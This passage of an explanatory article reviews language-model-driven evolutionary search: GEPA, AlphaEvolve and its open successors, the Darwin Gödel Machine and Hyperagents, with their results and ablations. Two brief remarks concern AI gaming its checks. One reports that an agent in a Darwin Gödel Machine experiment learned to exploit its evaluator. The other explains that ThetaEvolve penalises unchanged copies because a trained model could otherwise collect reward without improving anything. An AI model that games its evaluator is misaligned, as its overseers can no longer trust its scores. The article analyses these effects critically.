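Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that tries each task several times and adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark. A rollout is one attempt at a task, including its scoring.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
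|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
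| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about six points higher on average, and higher on every benchmark except AIME. Agrawal and colleagues say that it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, but that figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts before GEPA found its best prompt, which improved the score by less than two points. Over the full searches, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts. These counts also leave out the compute used to write the new prompts.

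The largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback named the missing documents. GRPO received only a score, so the comparison tests richer feedback as well as a different search method. GRPO may also have needed more rollouts, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use hundreds of thousands. They trained small add-on weights in most of these runs, but training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The mathematics results are less certain because GRPO's lead on AIME is only nine answers out of 150.

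The evolved prompts also worked on a different model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Much of what the search accumulated was therefore knowledge about the tasks rather than wording that suited one model.

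## AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with a fixed language model

AlphaEvolve evolves programs, whereas Promptbreeder and GEPA evolve prompts. The programs include, for example, rules for assigning jobs to computers and routines that look for dense packings of circles. Novikov and colleagues call the system a coding agent, but the population it evolves contains no agents. The language models that edit the programs are frozen. The 2025 experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model that supplied many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a more capable Google model that supplied occasional better ones.

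FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of language-model samples. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples.

### One cycle of the search

The user puts a pair of comments around each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The marked code has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. Novikov and colleagues illustrate a cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

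1. The controller draws a parent from the database, along with other stored programs to serve as inspiration. The parent's classifier labels 86.2% of images correctly, and that of the other program shown labels 79.6%.
2. The controller builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a request for an improvement. Users can add background such as equations or research papers. A language model can also write some of the instructions, which then evolve in a separate database.
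3. A language model replies with its reasoning and a list of edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the lines that replace them. In the example, the edits enlarge the network from three blocks to six and change the training rule to one that discourages large weights.
4. The controller applies the edits to a copy of the parent.
5. The evaluator tests the child in stages. A small test catches faulty programs, and only those that do well go on to harder ones. This saves a lot of computation when a full evaluation takes as much as 100 compute-hours. A separate language model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.
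6. The child returns to the database with its scores and output.

Many cycles run at once, so the controller can request new programs while it waits for slow evaluations to finish.

### Programs that search for the answer

In mathematics, users often want an object such as an arrangement of spheres, and the program is only a way to find it. AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that builds the object directly. This approach seems to suit symmetrical objects, because short programs can describe them. AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for the object within a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used this "search mode" for most of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with scoring a typical construction, but in search mode one call can produce a program that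 tries millions of constructions by itself.

Each new search program starts from the best construction found so far. Early in a run, successful programs tend to make large improvements to random arrangements, while later ones make fine adjustments. The final result often comes from several different programs run in sequence.

A program's score in this mode therefore depends partly on when it runs. Suppose one program improves a packing from 60 to 80 and a later one improves it from 90 to 91. The later program scores higher, though it may be worse at searching, and a program that did nothing in its place would still score 90. The construction passes from program to program much as trained weights do in population-based training, so a child can score as well as its parent without inheriting any of its ability to search.

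### Islands and grids

If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, its database would soon fill with close variants of that program. It uses ideas from two older methods to delay this.

One method divides the population into *islands*, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. If one program takes over an island, the others can still pursue different approaches. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system whose islands form a ring by default. At regular intervals, the system copies about a tenth of each island's programs, chosen from the best, to a neighbouring island. It does not copy the very best program or let any program migrate twice, which keeps a single successful program from spreading round the whole ring. Programs lose their record of parentage when they migrate, so anyone tracing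 a lineage would have to reconnect it.

The other method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features such as length or running time and keeps the best program in each cell. Suppose the programs pack boxes into a lorry, and the score is the percentage of the space they fill. With two features the grid has four cells:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | W, 71% | Empty |
| **Long** | X, 83% | Y, 88% |

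The search now produces Z, a short, slow program that fills only 54% of the lorry. It is the worst of the four, but the grid keeps it because its cell is empty. The next program, V, is long and fast and fills 80%. V beats both W and Z, but the grid rejects it because X has the same features and fills 83%. A database that kept the four highest scores would have kept V and discarded Z.

Z may contain an idea the others lack, such as placing the heaviest boxes last. If a language model develops that idea into a long, slow program that fills 91%, the new program replaces Y. But Z must first become a parent or appear in a prompt. If the controller gives every occupied cell equal odds, it picks Z a quarter of the time. If a program's odds are proportional to one divided by its rank, as in one of CodeEvolve's selection rules, the controller picks Z 12% of the time.

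A grid preserves variety only in the features it measures. If those are length and speed, two long, slow programs compete for the same cell even if they work on different principles, and a program that uses no new method can survive because of a trivial difference in length.

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database in one sentence, as an algorithm "inspired by a combination" of the two methods. They do not give the number of islands, the rules for migration, the features that define the grid, or the probability that a stored program becomes a parent. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that the size of the database is undisclosed too. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives program length and code complexity as examples of features, but only in a general description of the method. Outsiders therefore can't work out how strongly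 AlphaEvolve favours high-scoring programs, which matters for any comparison with biological selection.

Users can also encourage variety by supplying several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt gives the language model a wider range of ideas.

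### The ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested weakened versions of AlphaEvolve on a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. They also tried the first two versions below on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Version | What it removes |
|---|---|
| No evolution | Building on earlier programs: every prompt contains the same starting program |
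| No context | Background information about the problem |
| No evolved prompts | Instructions that the language model writes for itself |
| Small model only | The stronger model |
| No full-file evolution | Changes to any part of the program except its loss function, the quantity it tries to minimise |

The full system did best on both tasks, and the AlphaEvolve paper reports that every component made a significant difference. The paper presents the results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table of final scores, so the exact size of each effect is hard to judge.

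Without evolution, a language model has to make every useful change in a single reply. One successful matrix program needed 15 successive mutations, so it makes sense that starting afresh each time does worse. But a much simpler search that always edited the current best program could also accumulate changes, so the ablation shows the value of building on earlier work but not how much the islands, the grid and the choice of parents contribute.

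Assumpção and colleagues tested these parts in CodeEvolve, on the problem of fitting 32 circles into a square. The grid and the pattern of migration both affected whether the search beat AlphaEvolve's published result. Their main ablations used three runs each, and a component that helps CodeEvolve might matter less in AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models.

AlphaEvolve's results can depend heavily on the context in its prompt. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid with a certain property involving lines. In a grid of q² points, it found sets that left out roughly q log q points. They then added to the prompt only that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number of that order, and it eventually matched the known result. They also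 found that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users because of the advice they put in their prompts.

The stronger model was not always worth its price. On a problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed only about twice as many calls, so running it many times was the most economical way to beat the published record, costing a few dollars in total. But it never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets. A mixture of models sometimes did better than the expensive one alone, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions, though generally worse, added variety.

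### Results in mathematics and engineering

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, and a method derived from Strassen's 1969 work uses 49. The saving can be larger for big matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply the method again inside each block. Novikov and colleagues report improved methods for 14 combinations of matrix sizes.

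In this case, the evolving programs searched numerically for multiplication methods. Mutations added random noise to the search and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half values, so that the answer would be exact. The evaluator scored each program on the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and on how many of its random starts achieved that number. The second measure let selection favour a more reliable program before any had set a new record.

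Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems, where AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, but AlphaEvolve sometimes needed substantial help. For example, on a problem about sets of integers whose differences cover every number up to a limit, it could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. It then reached 2.6390 (lower is better).

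Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also sometimes struggles when scores do not rise gradually. For example, when they searched for a set of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs. The count does not rise when two cylinders move closer without touching, so selection does not favour that improvement.

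Engineers at Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. The new rule, a formula of a few lines, beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, it recovered idle capacity that averaged 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Another search sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus slightly shortened the training of the models that write its edits, although Novikov and colleagues note that such improvements take months to feed back into the system.

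In the encryption study, AlphaEvolve made several changes to speed up a central step of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but is extremely slow. It ran for up to 24 hours on 100 of Google's AI chips. One change let the program reuse values it had already loaded, which cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8. Splitting a large block of data in two, so that loading could overlap with calculation, cut it to 6.3. Removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats then almost halved the remaining time. Overall, the step became 2.5 times faster. The speed-ups were smaller on two operations from another encryption scheme, at 1.31 and 1.18 times.

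### Records that other systems have beaten

Other researchers soon improved on several of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records:

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 (ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and CodeEvolve) |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance among 16 points in a plane (lower is better) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 (CodeEvolve) |
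| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053, later 1.50316 | 1.50313 (ThetaEvolve) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9016 (Boyer and Li), then 0.961 (AlphaEvolve) |

The autocorrelation inequalities concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The mathematicians Boyer and Li beat AlphaEvolve's record on the second of these inequalities by using gradient-based methods, which follow the direction of steepest improvement. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and after a few hours it also discovered gradient-based methods, combined them with other tricks and retook the record by a wide margin. Its first record had evidently been far from the limit, and the longer search helped more than the small initial gain would have led one to expect.

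The other later improvements are tiny. For the 26 circles, the gain over AlphaEvolve is about 0.005%, but anyone can check the circles and confirm that it is real. Wang and colleagues' evaluator allowed errors of up to a millionth, but their solution still beats AlphaEvolve's after they shrink every circle enough to remove any overlap. CodeEvolve also passed AlphaEvolve's result, using only an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and about 900 calls costing roughly $6. This problem therefore doesn't require a strong proprietary model, although later teams had the advantage of knowing that AlphaEvolve's score was attainable.

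CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problem instances, but did worse on both hexagon-packing instances and both autocorrelation inequalities. On the second inequality, CodeEvolve's best score was about 0.90, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

### The open-source successors

OpenEvolve is an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. According to Wang and colleagues, its database holds 70 programs. When the database is full, the system deletes some to make room. ShinkaEvolve set its record for packing 26 circles with six proprietary language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, whereas AlphaEvolve had used two.

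CodeEvolve alternates between two kinds of mutation. It refines a good program by showing the language model the program's recent ancestors and the prompt that produced it. It explores by picking a program and a prompt at random and having a second language model rewrite the prompt before the first model uses it. If the best score stops rising, the system explores more often. Both kinds of mutation also show the model other programs whose ideas it can use. In the test with 32 circles, versions that showed these other programs without ancestors could beat AlphaEvolve's score, but versions that showed only ancestors could not. Ideas from other programs therefore seem to have been more useful than a program's own history, though showing both worked best.

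CodeEvolve scores its prompts as well as its programs, whereas Promptbreeder does not score its mutation-prompts. A prompt's fitness is the highest score of any program written with it, so a mediocre prompt can get a high fitness if one of its programs scores well by chance. This hardly affects the search, because exploration draws prompts at random and refinement reuses the prompt that was used to write the chosen parent program. As in Promptbreeder, prompts spread mainly because they are attached to successful variants.

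Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, giving each system the same small model, the same evaluation budget and three runs. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problem instances. For 32 circles, its average score was 2.938, compared with 2.849 for OpenEvolve and 2.532 for ShinkaEvolve. The test may understate what ShinkaEvolve can do, since its best result for 26 circles was 2.616, well below the 2.63598 it had reached with six stronger models.

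ThetaEvolve builds on OpenEvolve but enlarges the database to 10,000 programs. Wang and colleagues found that larger databases led to better final results when the search had enough computation to use them. At each step, the system draws 32 parents and asks for 16 edits of each, producing up to 512 children. It can also train the language model during the search by reinforcement learning on the children's scores. A model could then earn high rewards by copying the best program unchanged, so the evaluator gives such copies a negative score.

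In tests with two small models on four problems, training consistently led to better results than searching with frozen models. When Wang and colleagues froze the trained models and started new searches, the models also improved programs faster, even on problems the models had not trained on. Some of what ThetaEvolve learns is therefore stored in the mutation operator and carries over to new searches that start without any of the old programs.

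## The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code

Unlike the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves, the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine make new agents by rewriting copies of their own code. An agent that gets better at coding might therefore also get better at making new agents.

### The Gödel machine's requirement of proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewritten agent on a coding benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

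A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the program itself. It generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making each one immediately is better than leaving the code as it is. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile, because the search would continue if the code were left alone.

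The original Gödel machine can only make changes that it can prove are improvements, which would rule out nearly every improvement to a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the effect of adding a tool for running tests depends on how the language model was trained and on the task. A benchmark can measure that effect, but it can't show whether the change will lead to a dead end later. The archive partly makes up for this by keeping older agents available as parents.

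### One iteration

The starting agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and edits files, but it can only show or overwrite a whole file at a time. A run produces 80 new agents, each in six steps:

1. The controller picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. For SWE-bench, the record includes the agent's log, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. The model chooses one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
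3. The parent receives the request as a coding task and edits a copy of its own code. For this step it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024.
4. The controller tries the child on 10 tasks. If the child doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the controller discards it.
5. On SWE-bench, a working child then attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the other 50, and there is no third stage.
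6. The child joins the archive with its score, even if its parent scored higher.

The agents thus decide how to make the changes that o1 chooses. o1's prompt also contains advice from the researchers, such as to avoid endless loops and to design tools that work in any repository. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle diagnose their own failures, but they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

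Because o1 sees the hidden tests, answers could leak into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that aren't specific to one bug or repository, and they found no memorised answers when they inspected the logs and code changes. In a separate experiment, however, one agent learned to exploit its evaluator.

### The choice of parents

The controller gives each agent in the archive a weight:

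weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total. For an archive of three agents, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
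|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.047 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 2% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 71% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 27% |

The best agent has only a 27% chance because it already has four working children. Without the second factor, its chance would be 61%.

Suppose the controller picks the agent that scored 40%, and it produces a working child that scores 42%. The parent's weight halves, and the child enters the archive with a weight of 0.31. The child now has a 56% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 24% for its own parent and 18% for the agent that scored 50%. A reasonably good newcomer therefore gets an early chance to reproduce, even if another agent has a higher score.

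The formula counts an agent's working children but doesn't use their scores. It also doesn't count broken children, so an agent that produces only those keeps its full weight, and the controller may go on choosing it. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates parents by how well their descendants perform.

### Results of 2025

The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench, and the best agent in the archive scored 50.0%. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. The search had therefore produced an agent roughly as capable as a good one built by people, though it still scored below the best proprietary agents.

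The best agent's file tool could show selected lines and replace specific text. If an attempt changed nothing or only test files, the agent started again, up to three attempts in total. Other improvements included generating several solutions and using a language model to choose between them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work on each task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

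The 50.0% score comes from tasks that also guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high. The tasks also cover only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of the 200 come from Django, a Python framework for building websites.

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used during the search. If the best agent did as well on those tasks as it had during the search, it solved about 29% of the others.

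One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 on Polyglot using o3-mini. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% on the search tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the published 38.0% was not unusually high. Results on SWE-bench could vary more or less than this between runs.

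### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three weakened versions, each of which also ran for 80 iterations:

| Version | Which agent becomes the parent | Which agent edits the copy | SWE-bench | Polyglot search tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent, according to the formula | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best scorer | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
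| No self-improvement | Any agent, according to the formula | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration | The latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without open-ended exploration made no progress on Polyglot and little on SWE-bench. It keeps no archive and doesn't select parents by score, so the latest working agent becomes the next parent even if it is worse than the one before. The greedy version always chooses the best agent as the parent, which recovers 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. In these runs, choosing good parents accounted for more of the gain than giving weaker agents a chance.

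Spreading the choice still seems to have helped. The full system beat the greedy version by about 10 points on SWE-bench and by 8 on Polyglot, or four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the weakened versions. If the weakened versions' Polyglot scores varied as little as the full system's, gaps of 8 or 10 points would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

The versions compared also produced the same number of new agents on different budgets. A SWE-bench run without self-improvement, or without open-ended exploration, cost about $10,000, compared with $22,000 for the full system. Part of the difference presumably arose because better agents went on to longer tests. With $22,000, each weakened version could have produced more agents, though the one without open-ended exploration, which kept no archive, had shown little sign of improving.

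### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

If the search had only adapted its agents to one language model or one set of tasks, the improvements should disappear elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running the starting agent and the best evolved agents under new conditions:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
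| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another benchmark and another model. On Polyglot, it came within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gained more than it had with the model used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have worked poorly with the simple starting tools.

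The agent that was evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. With either Claude model, it solved only about three more of the 225 Polyglot tasks than the starting agent did. On SWE-bench it solved nine more tasks out of 200, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Polyglot improvements generalise across models, but these gains are too small to support that. The starting agent solved 32.0% of Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 14.2% with o3-mini, so the search may mainly have fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold.

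The Polyglot improvements did transfer between programming languages. An agent evolved only on Python tasks performed about as well in the other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

### Faults in SWE-bench

The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after engineers had screened them for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems, which were chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently. Some tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and others checked for features that the problem description did not mention. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

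The 200 tasks used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search included one faulty problem, django-14725. Its tests depend on a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require, so an agent could fix the problem as described and still fail. If o1 then received the log of that attempt, it would look for a weakness that the agent might not have.

These faults can't easily explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the starting agent and its descendants faced the same tests. The known faulty problems also make up only about 16% of the benchmark, although the problems OpenAI did not audit may include more.

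OpenAI also found that recent models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce original fixes or details of the problems. OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for memorisation. If that model had also memorised solutions, the starting agent could have used them too, but an evolved agent with better tools and more attempts might have used them more successfully. The 50.0% score is therefore a doubtful measure of how well the agent would repair unfamiliar code. The improvement is better supported, since much of it carried over to Polyglot.

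### Whether better coding means better self-modification

Zhang and colleagues make the key assumption that agents with higher coding scores are also better at modifying themselves. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task. For example, a tool that replaces one line instead of a whole file should help an agent fix other people's programs and make it less likely to break its own code.

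The best evidence for the assumption is the share of children that still worked, which on SWE-bench was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. The share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents edited themselves but had hardly improved at coding. This result fits the assumption too. The evolved agents evidently broke their children less often, but they may not have been better at producing children that outperformed their parents.

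The Polyglot results fit the assumption less well. Agents in that experiment used o3-mini for the benchmark but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best evolved agent was hardly better at Polyglot than the starting agent, so by the assumption it should have been hardly better at self-modification. Yet the full system scored 38.0%, compared with 28.0% when the starting agent made every edit. The difference is only five tasks and could be partly luck. Or the evolved agents may have become better at editing themselves in a way that Polyglot doesn't measure, since its exercises mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, whereas an agent's own code is spread over many files.

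Neither benchmark tests whether the agents can identify useful changes, because o1 chose the changes throughout. Researchers could test the assumption directly by giving the starting agent and an evolved agent the same code to improve, then comparing the resulting agents.

### Hyperagents, which can edit the modification procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change their language models, the diagnosis step, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the fixed diagnosis step limits how much the system can improve. The system also assumes that agents that get better at coding get better at editing their own code, and they argue that this link is unlikely to hold for other tasks. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for instance, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its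 own code.

The proposed solution is a hyperagent, a single program that contains two agents. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The first meta agent receives only a short instruction to modify any part of the code, along with access to earlier results and the number of iterations left. No separate model diagnoses failures for it. If it adds a memory or a better way to analyse failures, its offspring inherit the addition and can use it to make their own.

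A better meta agent spreads only if it produces better task agents, as with Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts. But Promptbreeder rarely used the mutation-prompts it had copied, whereas here the parent's meta agent makes every child, so selection has more chances to favour good meta agents.

The language models, tasks, evaluator and number of iterations stay fixed. The formula for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments, but it differs slightly from the original, with the average score of the three best agents replacing the 0.5 in the first factor. Under the original formula, agents scoring 80% and 90% would have first factors of 0.95 and 0.98, so selection would hardly distinguish them. Using an average that rises with the agents' scores keeps the difference significant.

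### Results outside coding

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on two tasks at once, for 100 iterations. In the first, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. For the held-out test, the agent had to write a reward function that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping.

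The table gives the median held-out score over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 modified the agents in these experiments.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a diagnosis prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
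| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the starting meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The scores of 0.0 for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. A gain from 50% to 71% is still substantial, and the hyperagents beat a handwritten reviewing agent that scored 63%. On the robot task, the hyperagents usually found rewards that encouraged jumping, while the hand-adapted version often produced rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

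Hyperagents did significantly better than the original system and both of their own weakened versions. Their difference from the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task. The experiment suggests that an editable procedure can replace adapting the diagnosis prompt by hand, but not that it does better.

Hyperagents had no clear advantage over the original system on Polyglot, which tests the kind of task the original diagnosis step was designed for. Their median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in its published run.

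### Whether the ability to improve carries over

A further experiment comes close to the direct test of self-modification. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on the paper and robot tasks and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent so that it could no longer improve itself, then let it produce up to 50 new task agents. They measured how much the best of these, chosen on separate validation problems, outperformed the task agent that the meta agent started from.

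From each of the five earlier runs, they transferred the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most. A child's gain counted at 60% of its value, a grandchild's at 36%, and so on, to favour hyperagents that led to quick improvements. They then tested the task agent and the meta agent separately:

| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
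| Neither agent | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both agents | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The transferred meta agents did far better than the starting meta agent in every run, even when both began with the same task agent. This is much stronger evidence of improved self-modification than the share of working children in the original system. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same task, but they depended on a handcrafted diagnosis step, which may have limited them.

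Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to general methods that the meta agents had added to their own code, such as tracking scores and keeping notes between iterations. During a paper-review run, one meta agent noted that its latest version accepted 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. It then rewrote the reviewing instructions to include clearer reasons for rejection.

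Fixing the output format could also account for much of the large improvement. The starting task agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading because it again used the wrong format. The starting meta agent rarely fixed this in 50 attempts, so it is a weak baseline.

The advantage also shrank in a longer experiment in which the meta agents could keep improving. After 200 iterations, hyperagents starting with the transferred code reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those starting from scratch, and the difference was not significant. The transferred methods seem to have sped up the search early on without clearly raising the level it could reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

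In another run, the search started with a transferred meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader with no formatting problem to fix. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

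## How language models generate variation

Hyperagents, Promptbreeder and AlphaEvolve all use a language model to write the changes that selection acts on. Population-based training doesn't use a language model and changes learning rates at random, regardless of whether a network was learning too fast or too slowly. Natural mutation is similar, since needing a mutation doesn't make an organism more likely to get it.

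Suppose a program that plans delivery routes crashes on one test because it divides by a distance of zero. Changing a random character in the code would almost never fix the crash and would often cause another error. A language model that has read the code, the score and the error message can add a check for zero in one edit. It might also replace the planning method with a better one from a textbook.

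Edits generated by a language model tend to be changes that the model predicts will help. They also tend to use methods and libraries that are common in its training data. A method to which the model assigns a low probability may never appear, however many children the controller requests, and selection can only act on variants that have been generated.

### Nine kinds of edit

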